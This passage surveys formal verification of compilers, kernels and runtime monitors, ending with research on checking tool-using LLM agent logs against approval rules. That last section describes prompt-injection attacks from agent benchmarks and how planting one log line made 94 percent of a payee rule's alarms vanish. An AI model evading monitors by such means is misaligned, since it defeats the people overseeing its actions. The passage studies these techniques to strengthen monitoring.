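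One mismatch involved enumerations, which are lists of named constants. The C standard lets the compiler choose their size. The seL4 parser treated them as 32-bit, while GCC on Arm uses the smallest size that fits the values. The developers resolved this by specifying 32-bit integers in the source.

The trusted base thus no longer includes the compiler and the parser, but it now includes the Arm model, the SMT solvers, the comparison tool and the step that reads the binary into HOL4. The three parts of the proof fit together logically, but they run in separate tools, and no single theorem covers the whole path. Sewell re-proved some of the comparison tool's rules in Isabelle/HOL as a first step towards repeating the entire comparison there. The 2013 proof also assumes that the binary is loaded into memory correctly.

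### Gaps that the comparison exposed in the source proof

Sewell and colleagues found no bugs in GCC during the 2013 work, although the seL4 team had previously worked around compiler defects. The comparison did show that the seL4 proof had not established everything GCC relied on.

When C code reads p[42], the compiler may assume that p and p[42] lie in the same array. GCC used this rule to infer that two of the kernel's message buffers could not overlap, which allowed it to reorder reads and writes. The seL4 proof had shown that each address was valid, but not that the addresses lay in the same array. When Sewell added this condition to the proof, it was false as stated. The proof includes a record of the type of object in each part of memory, and that record listed the slots of some tables but not the arrays that contained them. Correcting the record and repairing the proofs took seven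 weeks.

A start-up function outside the original proof shifted a constant so far left that its sign changed, which the C standard leaves undefined. The guard against this always failed, so the C graph always reached Err. Because the comparison assumes that Err is never reached, it would have accepted any binary for that function. Sewell's tool caught the error because it also checks that a function's guards can all be true together. Marking the constant as unsigned fixed the problem.

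### The state of the tool since 2021

In *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, Heiser (2021) announced that the proof for 64-bit RISC-V processors now extended to the binary, a first for any 64-bit architecture. But the seL4 Foundation's list of verified configurations shows binary correctness for only one board, the 32-bit Arm Sabre Lite, and none of its RISC-V entries lists the property.

A binary proof also goes out of date when either the kernel or the compiler changes. In September 2025, Spinale reported that the tool needed work to catch up with both. The seL4 Foundation was funding a rewrite, with the check phase complete and the search phase in progress. Support for 64-bit Arm and optimisation level 2 were later goals. An operator who runs the spending gate on a 64-bit Arm or x86 server therefore has a proof about the kernel's C code but must trust the compiler.

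The project's notes, *seL4 binary verification*, describe features for checking that the rewritten validator behaves identically to the old one, down to the scripts it sends to the solvers. This parity testing would not catch mistakes that the old validator already makes.

Other validators look for bugs in compilers, as Necula's did. Alive2 does this for LLVM, the compiler framework behind the standard Rust compiler and many others. It takes a piece of LLVM's intermediate code before and after an optimisation and uses an SMT solver to check whether the second version refines the first. It unrolls loops only up to a fixed limit, so it can miss a bug that appears after more iterations. In 2021, Lopes, Lee and colleagues reported that Alive2 had found 47 new bugs when run on LLVM's unit tests, and that LLVM's developers had already fixed 28 of them. The work also led to eight corrections to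 LLVM's language reference, whose definition of the intermediate code was unclear or wrong in places.

Khan's budget library is written in Rust, so Alive2 could check many of the optimisations that LLVM applies to it. Those checks would not be enough to prove Khan's conjecture that the library's guarantees survive compilation, because Alive2 doesn't check the translation from Rust into LLVM's intermediate code or from that code into machine instructions.

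## CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that it translates every program correctly. That single proof removes the need to check each binary against its source, which is what the seL4 team did. It produces assembly code for Arm, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors. Xavier Leroy led the work at Inria, a French research institute, and the first public version came out in 2008.

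### The theorem

Three kinds of behaviour appear in the theorem as Leroy stated it in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009). A program can finish, run forever or "go wrong", which means that it performs an undefined operation such as reading past the end of an array. Each behaviour also includes the trace of the program's inputs and outputs. Write *S* ⇓ *B* if the source program *S* can behave as *B*, and *C* ⇓ *B* if the compiled program *C* can. *S* is safe if none of its behaviours goes wrong. The theorem is:

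If CompCert compiles a source program *S* into code *C* without reporting an error, and *S* is safe, then every observable behavior of *C* is also a possible behavior of *S*.

This is also refinement, but it compares whole behaviours instead of finite traces. The compiled program therefore can't hang where the source would have continued, whereas trace refinement would allow it to. The implication holds in only one direction because C often lets the compiler choose things such as the order in which it evaluates parts of an expression.

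Leroy proved the theorem by showing that whenever the source program takes a step, the compiled program can take matching steps with the same inputs and outputs. This shows that *S* ⇓ *B* implies *C* ⇓ *B* for every *B* that doesn't go wrong. This implication from source to compiled code would still allow *C* to have other behaviours, but the assembly language in the proof is deterministic, so *C* has exactly one behaviour for given inputs. If the safe program *S* behaves as *B*, then *B* is the only possible behaviour of *C* for those inputs.

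A compiler that rejects every program would satisfy the theorem, just as a gate that refuses every payment satisfies its spending limit. Leroy relies on ordinary testing to show that CompCert accepts useful programs.

### One proof for each pass

The 2009 compiler translated C to PowerPC assembly in 14 passes, using eight intermediate languages. Early passes removed features specific to C, and later ones chose instructions, assigned registers and laid out the stack. Leroy gave each language a formal semantics (a mathematical definition of what its programs do) and proved each pass correct separately.

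The proofs then chain together. Suppose one pass turns *S* into *I* and the next turns *I* into *C*. If *S* is safe, every behaviour of *I* is a behaviour of *S*, so *I* is safe too. The second pass's proof requires *I* to be safe, so it applies, and every behaviour of *C* is a behaviour of *I* and hence of *S*.

Leroy wrote the verified passes as functions in the language of Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. The proofs are about these functions, which a tool translates into the programming language OCaml to produce a compiler that runs. The development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, of which 14 percent defined the compiler's algorithms and 76 percent were proof.

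### A verified checker for an unverified algorithm

One pass assigns the program's temporary variables to registers. The program can use any number of these variables, but a processor has only a few registers. Two variables can share a register only if the program never needs both values at once.

In the spending gate, *spent* and *amount* must both be available when the code adds them. If the compiler put them in the same register, the gate would add one of them to itself and compare the wrong total with the limit.

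CompCert builds a graph with an edge between any two temporaries that must stay apart, then looks for an assignment that gives connected temporaries different locations. Fast methods for finding good assignments are hard to prove correct, so Leroy wrote this step in OCaml without a proof. A small checker, proved correct in Coq, then tests the result:

- Connected temporaries have different locations.
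- No temporary has a hardware register that the graph rules out for it.
- Integers and floating-point numbers are in locations of the right kind.

If a test fails, compilation stops, so a bug in the unproved step can make a build fail but can't produce a wrong program. This is translation validation with a proved validator, and Leroy showed that it is as strong as a proof of the compiler. In the seL4 binary check, by contrast, the comparison tool and its solvers remain in the trusted base.

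The checker relies on the graph having every necessary edge, so Leroy also proved that it does. The state relation for this pass requires each temporary to have the same value as its assigned location, but only while the program might still read the temporary. While working through the simulation proof, Leroy found that the textbook rules for adding edges were the minimum needed for the proof to succeed.

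### From a proof about C to a proof about assembly

Suppose a developer proves that the spending gate's C source never goes wrong and never pays out more than 50,000 cents in a day. Every behaviour of the compiled gate is then also a behaviour of the source, so the compiled gate stays within the limit too. The same argument works for any property of observable behaviour, and the developer needs no further proof about the assembly code.

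The property must concern behaviour an outside observer can see, such as the calls that send payments. CompCert's *Context and motivations* excludes execution time and memory use from observable behaviour, so a proof that the gate always answers within a second would not carry over to the compiled code. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) note in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that CompCert does not model concurrency, so the theorem does not cover a gate whose threads share the counter *spent*. It does not cover Khan's budget library either, because CompCert compiles only C.

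### What undefined behaviour does to the promise

The theorem applies only if the source program is safe, which is hard to achieve in C. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C99 standard. Once a program executes any of them, the compiled code may do anything.

In *The structure of CompCert*, AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, gives the example of a program that writes past the end of an array. The write may land in unused space and do no harm. It may overwrite the function's return address, so that the processor jumps somewhere arbitrary. Or the compiler may delete the write because nothing reads the array afterwards. All three outcomes are consistent with CompCert's theorem. AbsInt describes the compiled program as "improving" on the source when it replaces undefined behaviour with something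 more defined.

A compiler can remove a security check when the source code has undefined behaviour. Yang and colleagues describe a case from Google's Native Client, a sandbox for untrusted code. A routine rewrite introduced a shift of a 32-bit number by 32 places, which C leaves undefined, and the compiler turned one of the sandbox's safety checks into an instruction that did nothing.

CompCert gives some of these operations a definite meaning. According to Inria's *Bytes and pointers in CompCert*, signed integers wrap round on overflow, while using an invalid pointer remains undefined. If a sum in the spending gate wraps round to a negative value and passes the check, CompCert preserves that behaviour exactly. The program has overspent without going wrong in the theorem's sense, so only the proof about the source can rule this out.

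The programmer may add an overflow test that refuses a payment if *spent* + *amount* is less than *spent*. The test works under CompCert, but other compilers may delete it because they can assume that signed overflow never happens. Yang and colleagues observed that versions of GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler evaluated (x+1)>x as true for every x.

### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues spent three years looking for compiler bugs with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Their work is the study of compiler defects that Sewell and colleagues cited.

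In each test, the test harness compiles one random program with several compilers and runs the results. Each run prints a checksum of the program's global variables. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers, a majority vote suggests which.

The vote is meaningful only if each program has a single correct result. Csmith therefore had to avoid all 191 undefined behaviours, and also 52 unspecified ones, where the standard lets a compiler choose. It builds each program from the top down, picking statements and expressions at random from a grammar. After each choice, it analyses which variables the new code may read or write and where pointers may point, and discards the code if it could be unsafe. It also wraps risky arithmetic in functions that check for overflow and forces array indices into range. About 10 percent of the programs seemed never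 to finish, so the harness stopped them after a time limit.

Large programs worked best. In a comparison of sizes, programs of around 81 kilobytes exposed the most distinct crashes in a day of testing.

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, evaluated 1 > 255 as true when the two numbers had different character types, even with optimisation turned off.

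Most such errors were rare by the end. In a separate run of a million programs, the newest GCC gave wrong results at a rate of 0.0054 percent and the newest LLVM at 0.0002 percent. The random programs exercised little compiler code that the existing test suites had not, yet they found bugs those suites had missed. Running a line of code in a test therefore seems to be weak evidence that it works for other inputs.

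Differential testing can't detect an error that all the compilers share. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, which they suggest is because compilers differ so much internally. But in an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson, separate teams wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs had many errors in common.

### Where the CompCert bugs were

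The bugs in CompCert fell into a few groups:

- Six bugs in the unverified front end, which reads the C text, silently produced wrong code. One made CompCert 1.6 evaluate −1 <= (1 && x) as false, although the right-hand side is always 0 or 1.
- Two bugs made CompCert reserve stack space with an instruction whose number didn't fit in its 16-bit field. The assembler rejected the code.
- A handful of bugs made the compiler itself crash.

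CompCert was the only compiler tested that had no bugs in its middle stage, where optimisation happens. Leroy responded to the front-end bugs by extending the verified part to cover C's implicit conversions between integer types. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had tested the development version for six years of processor time without finding a case where it compiled a program incorrectly.

The stack-space bugs show the limit of CompCert's proof. The proof was valid, but the formal semantics of PowerPC assembly didn't limit the size of the number in the instruction that allocates stack space. As a result, a verified pass produced an instruction with a number too large to encode, and only the unverified assembler caught the error.

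Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, with function inlining switched on for the second run. He found no wrong code in either run. With optimisation off, GCC failed once in the two million tests and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, never did. Regehr argues in CompCert's favour that it generates faster code than GCC and Clang do with optimisation off. With optimisation on, he expects them to miscompile a few programs in every million.

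Leroy replied that Csmith had still been a great help. Support for 64-bit integers had added new cases throughout the compiler, and Csmith found several that made the compiler stop with an internal error, a kind of failure the theorem allows.

### Why the verified passes held

Compilers often go wrong because an optimisation is valid only under some condition that the code checks incompletely. An ordinary compiler can pass every test even though a developer forgot a condition, but in CompCert the correctness proof for that optimisation would fail. For example, if register allocation left out a necessary edge of its interference graph, the simulation proof would fail at the instruction where two live values shared a location.

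The proof also covers unusual combinations of features, the source of many of the bugs that Csmith found. Leroy described inlining as painful to formalise, but writing down the right invariant established correctness for all programs at once.

Csmith's evidence is also incomplete. In 2011 it generated no floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion or function pointers, so confidence in the verified passes rests mainly on the proof for those features. Csmith's creators also considered it poor at finding departures from the C standard.

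### What CompCert still takes on trust

Monniaux and Boulmé examined everything outside the proof that could make CompCert produce wrong code. They found no bugs in the verified parts. Most of the bugs they found were in the last steps before assembly code, and a few were in the front end.

The front end turns source text into the syntax tree that the theorem is about. CompCert gained a verified parser in 2014 and a verified type checker in 2015, but other steps remain unproved, including elaboration, which simplifies the tree and adds types. One elaboration bug affected a program with a three-byte global array and a four-byte local array of the same name. A second local array was supposed to be the same size as the first local array, but CompCert gave it three bytes. Correct C code that copied four bytes into it would therefore overwrite other memory.

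At the other end, the proof stops at a data structure that describes assembly instructions. Some of these are pseudo-instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", and unproved OCaml code expands them into real ones. A mistake in this code's test for whether two registers were the same silently produced wrong memory copies on four processor families. CompCert uses block copies when a C program assigns one structure to another, as a monitor might do with an incoming request.

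Next, CompCert prints the instructions as text. Because of a bug, this step printed the operands of some multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order. In CompCert-KVX, a variant for another processor, it printed "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. These instructions are rare, so the mistakes went unnoticed for some time.

Monniaux and Boulmé also found errors that had done no harm yet. The specification lists which registers each pseudo-instruction overwrites, and for several processors the list was incomplete. CompCert happened not to keep anything important in the omitted registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used them, with a complete proof, and the compiler would still have produced wrong code.

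CompCert uses an assembler and linker from another toolchain, such as GCC's. AbsInt sells Valex, which compares the final binary with CompCert's internal assembly code. A research extension, CompCertELF, adds a verified assembler for x86. The theorem also assumes that libraries built with other compilers follow the same conventions for passing values. If code on one side relies on the upper half of a 64-bit register being zero and code on the other side leaves arbitrary bits there, a correct check may read the wrong amount.

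Coq has had about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé think a developer is very unlikely to run into one by accident, prove something false with it and not notice. They know of no case where a bug in the Coq-to-OCaml translator made CompCert miscompile a program, although CompCert may be the only large project that depends on the translator.

CompCert's proof also uses axioms, statements that Coq accepts without proof. Three are standard principles of logic that other work has shown to be consistent together. Others declare that an OCaml function exists, so that verified code can call it. In Coq, such a function always returns the same result for the same input. An OCaml function that returns the number of times it has been called would break this rule, and Coq could then prove that two results are equal when they differ at run time. The register allocator has a few global variables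 that might affect its results in this way. This would cause harm only if CompCert called the allocator twice on the same input and relied on getting the same result.

Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that researchers have concentrated on the wrong risks. Much academic effort goes into removing axioms and verifying the translation to OCaml, where they found no bugs. They would rather test every case of the printing and expansion code and, above all, validate the assembly specification against real processors.

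### CompCert in 2025 and 2026

CompCert is still in active development, and its fixes follow a similar pattern. The project's news page lists version 3.16 in September 2025 and version 3.17 in February 2026. The release notes in NewReleases' *github AbsInt/CompCert v3.17* include two fixes to the handling of C source, one to how switch statements convert their case values and one to arithmetic performed at compile time. A monitor that chooses a rule by switching on an action's code depends on the switch fix. Another fix is for 64-bit Arm, where CompCert sometimes generated memory accesses with addressing modes that the processor doesn't support.

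Aviation authorities now accept the theorem in place of some testing. In early 2026, CompCert qualified for use on a flight computer of the ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. According to Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), formal verification of the source can replace certain tests of the compiled code, even when compiler optimisation is on.

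Framatome, which builds protection systems for nuclear reactors, checks its generated C code before compiling it with CompCert. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how engineers draw a diagram of connected function blocks and a generator turns it into C. A separate verifier then checks that the C code contains the same blocks and connections and calls each block after the blocks that feed it. The verifier shares no code with the generator, so that one mistake can't affect both. CompCert compiles the program only if this check succeeds, and Framatome avoids the compiler's unproved extensions. The same arrangement could connect a monitor's formal policy to its source code, if a tool generated the source.

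Framatome's generated code copies many small structures, so it relies heavily on the unproved memory-copy step in which Monniaux and Boulmé reported the register bug. Berard and colleagues replaced most of that step in Chamois-CompCert, a research version of the compiler. A proved pass now splits each copy into pieces that the processor can move with a single load and store, and the unproved code only translates each size of piece. The new version also merges neighbouring copies and moves more bytes at a time where alignment allows. Together, these changes made the affected functions 1.64 times as fast on average. Framatome has not yet added them to its production toolchain.

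## Monitors generated from a proof

CompCert preserves what a developer has proved about a monitor's source code, but the developer still has to write that code and prove that it follows the policy. An alternative is to generate the monitor from the theorem about the policy. Robotics researchers did this because they can't prove refinement in advance. A robot's behaviour depends on friction, worn motors and people who step in its way, and nobody has an exact description of these factors to compare with a model.

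*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) checks a system against its model while the system runs. It starts from a model, proved safe, of the control software and its physical surroundings, and derives a condition on two successive states, such as the distance and speed before and after a decision. If the measured values satisfy the condition, the model could have taken the same step. If the system also starts in a state that the safety theorem covers and every step passes the check, then by induction the whole run is a run of the model, and the theorem applies to it. Forward simulation has a similar step condition, but the seL4 team proved theirs for all runs, while ModelPlex tests each run as it happens.

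The theorem prover KeYmaera X derives the condition. It starts with the formula "the model has a run from the old state to the new state". That formula contains loops, free choices and differential equations, which a program can't evaluate quickly, so the prover replaces them step by step with simpler formulas that imply the original, until only arithmetic remains. The prover then discards any part that is true for all values, and the rest becomes the monitor. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to self-driving cars, describes the last step as finishing the proof at run time with measured values.

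Mitsch and Platzer show how easy it is to get such a condition wrong by hand. In their water tank model, the controller sets a timer to 0 and water then flows for a while. The timer is no longer 0 by the next measurement, so a monitor written by copying the 0 from the controller would check for the wrong value.

### A robot that must stop before an obstacle

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, apply the method to a small robot that drives towards an obstacle. Its top speed *V* is 25 cm/s, and its controller makes a new decision at least every ε = 0.22 seconds. Let *d* be the distance to the obstacle. The model gives the controller two options:

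- If *d* ≥ ε*V*, it may choose any speed from 0 to *V*.
- It may stop at any time.

The robot then moves at the chosen speed *v* for at most ε seconds, and the cycle repeats. The theorem is that *d* never falls below 0. The robot can travel at most ε*V*, here 5.5 cm, before its next decision. If *d* is at least 5.5 cm, the robot can't reach the obstacle in one cycle, and if it stops, *d* stays the same. So if *d* is at least 0 before a cycle, it is at least 0 throughout that cycle and, by induction, throughout every later one.

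Write *v*⁺ for the speed that the controller proposes. Apart from some bookkeeping about the clock and the constants, the monitor that ModelPlex derives is:

(*d* ≥ ε*V* and 0 ≤ *v*⁺ ≤ *V*) or *v*⁺ = 0

The monitor accepts full speed when the robot is 75 cm from the obstacle. It also accepts full speed at 6 cm, because the robot will still be at least 0.5 cm away at the next check. At 5 cm, it accepts only a stop. A monitor that tested only the safety condition *d* ≥ 0 would allow full speed at 5 cm, and the robot would hit the obstacle 0.2 seconds later, before the next check.

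The derived monitor also refuses some safe commands. A robot 5 cm away and moving at 10 cm/s covers only 2.2 cm before its next decision, but the monitor refuses the command because the rule in the model assumes top speed. To allow such commands, a team has to change the model and redo the proof.

Another derived condition, the plant monitor, checks the physical world ("plant" is the engineers' word for the thing under control). After each cycle, the sensors report a new distance *d*⁺ and the time *t*⁺ since the last decision, and the monitor requires:

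0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε and *d*⁺ ≥ *v*(ε − *t*⁺)

The robot must have enough room left for the rest of the cycle. If it is driving at 25 cm/s and the reading comes after 0.2 seconds, the obstacle must be at least 0.5 cm away. The check fails if the obstacle has moved too close or the reading is late. Bohrer and colleagues don't require the exact distance the model predicts, because real sensors always deviate a little.

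The controller and plant monitors give different protection. If the controller monitor rejects a proposed speed, the program stops the robot instead, and the safety proof still applies. If the plant monitor's check fails, the world has already departed from the model, so stopping is only a best effort. Mitsch and Platzer's prediction monitor allows earlier intervention by checking whether the next state could be unsafe if the world deviates from the model by up to a fixed amount. It needs that bound because no monitor can guarantee safety against unlimited deviation.

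After every payment, a plant monitor for the spending gate could compare the payment provider's balance with the counter *spent*. It would have caught the extra 100 cents in Nandi and colleagues' simulation, but only after the money had been paid.

### From real numbers to machine code

VeriPhy turns the proved model into a program. The developer supplies the theorem and a controller, which can be written in any language and needs no proof. VeriPhy wraps the controller in a loop, called a sandbox, that reads the sensors, gets a command from the controller, checks it, and sends the motors either that command or a stop command. The loop then reads the sensors again and runs the plant monitor. A proof in KeYmaera X shows that the robot stays safe as long as the plant monitor passes.

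At this stage the sandbox still calculates with real numbers, which have unlimited precision. VeriPhy replaces each one with an interval whose lower and upper bounds are 32-bit integers. A comparison can now be true, false or, if the intervals overlap, unknown. A sum that is too large becomes infinity instead of wrapping round to a negative number. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that if a comparison is true of the intervals, it is also true of the real numbers inside them. The sandbox stops the robot if the result is unknown, so rounding may cause a needless stop but can't let a bad command through.

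The units keep the robot's arithmetic simple. Multiplying speed in millimetres per second by time in milliseconds gives distance in micrometres. The threshold is 250 × 220 = 55,000 micrometres, and the starting distance of 750,000 micrometres fits easily into 32 bits.

The sandbox then becomes a program in CakeML, a functional programming language whose compiler has a correctness proof in HOL4. Bohrer and colleagues proved that the program can end in only these ways:

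- The starting conditions don't hold, and it does nothing.
- It runs until someone tells it to stop, and every step is one that the sandbox allows.
- The plant monitor fails, and it leaves the loop at once with an error.

The compiler's theorem carries this result down to machine code for Arm and x64 processors, with one exception. The compiled program may also run out of memory and exit, and the safety guarantee leaves that case out. Each arrow below stands for a theorem:

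machine code → CakeML program → sandbox with intervals → sandbox with real numbers → safe robot

Developers have since built other verified compilers on CakeML. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) describes one for Dafny, a language with built-in support for proofs, and mentions others for a Haskell-like language and for systems programming.

### What VeriPhy takes on trust

The user has to write the C functions that read the sensors and drive the motors. About 150 lines of HOL4 specify what these functions must do, but nobody proves that they do it. For example, the function that reads the distance must return the true distance. The proof about the CakeML program treats every reading as exact, but the robot's laser sensor was off by up to 3 cm and detected about 94 percent of obstacles. Bohrer and colleagues added a safety margin of about 3 cm to compensate for the distance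 error, which is not part of the proof.

The theorem also assumes a decision every 0.22 seconds, but VeriPhy doesn't prove that the program is fast enough. The program clears unused memory in every cycle to make its running time predictable. The plant monitor raises an alarm if a cycle takes too long, but by then the robot has already driven further than the model allows.

The untrusted controller must also be unable to overwrite the sandbox's memory. VeriPhy assumes this, and seL4's integrity theorem could guarantee it on processors where the theorem holds.

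The chain passes through three provers, so a mistake could arise between them. To guard against errors in KeYmaera X, Bohrer and colleagues export its proofs, which run to about 200,000 steps, and check them with a program whose algorithm they verified in Isabelle/HOL. This takes 6.5 seconds for the robot. However, they translated the checker's definitions from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4 by hand, did not verify its parser, and trust the real-arithmetic solver.

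### The robot experiments

The proof covers the safety of each command, so the experiments tested whether the monitor was practical. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight at it. A correct controller never set off the monitor. When a faulty controller sped up near the obstacle, the sandbox took over at about 4.6 cm and stopped the robot at about 2.6 cm. The robot also followed an obstacle that moved away and stopped before one that approached.

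Each cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because of a slow Python driver for the distance sensor. The 5.5 cm threshold is therefore largely due to that driver, and a faster driver would let the robot drive closer.

In simulation, small disturbances caused no alarm, while large ones and an obstacle deliberately driven at the robot set off the plant monitor. VeriPhy has also generated sandboxes for a train controller and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration. Bohrer's project page, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, lists a 2019 extension to robots that follow waypoints.

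### A verified monitor for event logs

ModelPlex compares two successive states, but many rules for agents depend on a longer history. An owner might want an agent to delete a file only if the user approved deleting that same file within the past 24 hours. Metric first-order temporal logic can express this:

delete(*f*) → ONCE[0, 24] approved(*f*)

ONCE means "at some point in the past", the numbers limit how many hours back to look, and the variable *f* ties the approval to the file.

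VeriMon is a monitor for such rules. Joshua Schneider (not the Schneider who wrote *Enforceable Security Policies*), Basin and colleagues wrote its algorithm in Isabelle/HOL, proved it correct and generated OCaml code from it, as described in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*. VeriMon takes the rule as input, whereas ModelPlex derives a new monitor for each model. One proof therefore covers every rule VeriMon accepts, and an owner can change the policy without a new proof.

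VeriMon builds a table for each part of a rule, listing the values that make that part true, then combines the tables much as a database does. The tables have to be finite, so VeriMon rejects a standalone formula such as "*f* was not deleted", which infinitely many names satisfy.

Rules about the future make the monitor wait. Suppose every request needs an answer one or two hours later. Requests *d* and *e* arrive at hour 1, the answer to *d* comes at hour 2, and the next event is the answer to *e* at hour 5. VeriMon can't report the violation for *e* until hour 5, when that answer arrives. A gate that has to decide before an action takes effect therefore needs rules about the past.

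The theorem guarantees that every violation VeriMon reports is real, and that it eventually reports every violation that the events so far have made certain. The definitions and proofs take only 3,000 lines. The proof does not cover about 130 lines of connecting code or the parsers for rules and logs, which come from MonPoly, an older unverified monitor. In one test VeriMon processed about 4,000 events a second and MonPoly processed 23,000, but 4,000 is still far more than a single agent needs.

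Schneider and colleagues then used VeriMon to test MonPoly and another unverified monitor, DejaVu. They generated 1,000 random rules for each combination of rule size and number of variables, and ran each rule on four random logs. They found two bugs in MonPoly. It reported a violation at a position after the end of the log, and gave wrong results for certain rules in which the same condition appeared twice with its variables in a different order. The second bug was in a heavily optimised part of the code.

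DejaVu differed from the standard meaning of the logic in three ways, all involving equations or other arithmetic comparisons. In the clearest case, a rule required the event P(24), and DejaVu reported no violation on a log without it because it considers only values that have already appeared in the log. Its developers had documented part of this behaviour. DejaVu also failed to parse rules that consisted only of comparisons.

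When VeriMon's output differs from another monitor's, VeriMon's proof usually settles which one is wrong, so testers don't need a majority vote, as they do with Csmith. But VeriMon uses MonPoly's parsers, so comparing the two can't reveal a parser bug, because both would parse a rule incorrectly in the same way.

*A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* describes a later version, VeriMon+, which supports sums and averages. With sums, an owner could write the daily spending limit as a rule.

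### Replaying recorded agent runs

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined how well temporal rules work on agent logs. They used recorded runs from three public benchmarks instead of running agents themselves, converted the tool calls into events and checked the events against five rules. Each rule requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration.

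AgentDojo contains runs in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or other text that the agent reads. STAC has 483 attacks built from calls that look harmless individually. R-Judge has 571 records labelled as safe or unsafe behaviour. The AgentDojo figures below are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and count only attacks that succeeded.

| Recorded runs | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
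|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking only | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, travel only | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| STAC | 71.8% | no harmless runs |
| R-Judge | 23.6% | 16.3% |

The 29.3 percent rate comes from only 123 harmless runs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 22 and 38 percent. Even the low end would be too high for a gate that blocks actions, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend these rules only for choosing which runs a person should review. In 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. But the agents in these records never had to react to a refusal, so the study can't show how many attacks a live gate would stop.

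The false alarms occur because AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so the rules flag every risky action, as a list of forbidden words would. The user sends only one message, at the start of each run, and so can't approve anything the agent later proposes. In STAC, the user gave permission before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 cases. Approvals are much more common in τ-bench, a benchmark without attacks whose policy tells agents to ask before they change anything. The user gave permission before the change in 52.5 percent of its 1,980 runs.

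Rules that use more of the log do better. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule about moving money with one that flags a transfer only if the payee does not appear in earlier account data. On the banking tasks, false alarms from this rule fell from 44 to 24 percent, while detection fell from 79.2 to 70 percent. Fewer false alarms were expected because the new rule can only remove alarms. The more useful finding is that detection fell by only 9.2 percentage points.

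An attacker can exploit that rule by writing to the log. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line in each flagged run that made the attacker's account look like a past payee, and 94 percent of the banking alarms disappeared. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent itself had made. The planted line no longer worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still evade the rule.

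None of the three attack benchmarks records real times, so the study could test time limits only on logs its authors wrote. Kekatos and colleagues propose giving every event twelve fields: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, the state before and after, and how far to trust the data's origin. A control layer could record these when the agent calls a tool.

The study also shows how a verified monitor can produce wrong results. On the STAC log, MonPoly, VeriMon, DejaVu and the team's program all flagged the same 347 attacks, but all four depended on one unverified script to translate tool calls into events. The script counted a call as an approval if the tool's name contained certain word fragments, including "ack" for "acknowledge". In AgentDojo, "ack" also matched the tools that add people to Slack and remove them, so each call to those tools counted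 as an approval and disabled the rules for the rest of the run. After the team fixed the script, detection on the Slack tasks rose from 40.3 to 63.9 percent.

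## Amazon's two authorization engines

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has built two authorization engines, which are programs that decide who may do what. For the engine that controls access to its own cloud services, AWS used an approach similar to that of VeriPhy and VeriMon, which get their running code from a verified definition. For the other engine, Cedar, programmers wrote the production code by hand and test it against a proved model. Several people worked on both engines.

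### Cedar's model and its proofs

Cedar is an open-source language for authorization policies. An application sends Cedar's engine a request that specifies a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource, and the engine returns allow or deny. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) uses a to-do list application as an example. One policy permits users to do anything with lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. The engine allows a request only if it satisfies at least one permit policy and no forbid policy.

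Inside the engine, an evaluator works out whether each policy's conditions hold, and an authorizer combines the results into a decision. Before policies are used, a separate validator checks them against a schema, which lists the application's types of user and resource and their attributes. If someone types resource.pwner instead of resource.owner, the validator reports it. Without that check, the typo would cause an error at run time, and the engine ignores any policy that causes an error. Ignoring a permit policy is harmless, but if the engine ignores a forbid policy, requests that the policy should block may be allowed.

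The team modelled all three components in Lean. The model of the authorizer takes only a few lines. It collects the satisfied forbid policies and the satisfied permit policies, and returns allow if there are none of the former and at least one of the latter. Disselkoen and colleagues proved seven properties of the model, including these:

- A satisfied forbid policy always leads to a denial.
- The order of the policies makes no difference.
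- A policy that the validator accepts never causes a type error.
- Every function terminates.

The team found four bugs in the validator while working on the proofs. Lean accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it terminates, and while writing that proof the team discovered that the validator could run forever on certain inputs. The other three came up in the proof about type errors, which took 18 person-days according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*.

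*Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* describes an earlier model written in Dafny. AWS says it adopted Lean for its speed, libraries and small proof-checking kernel.

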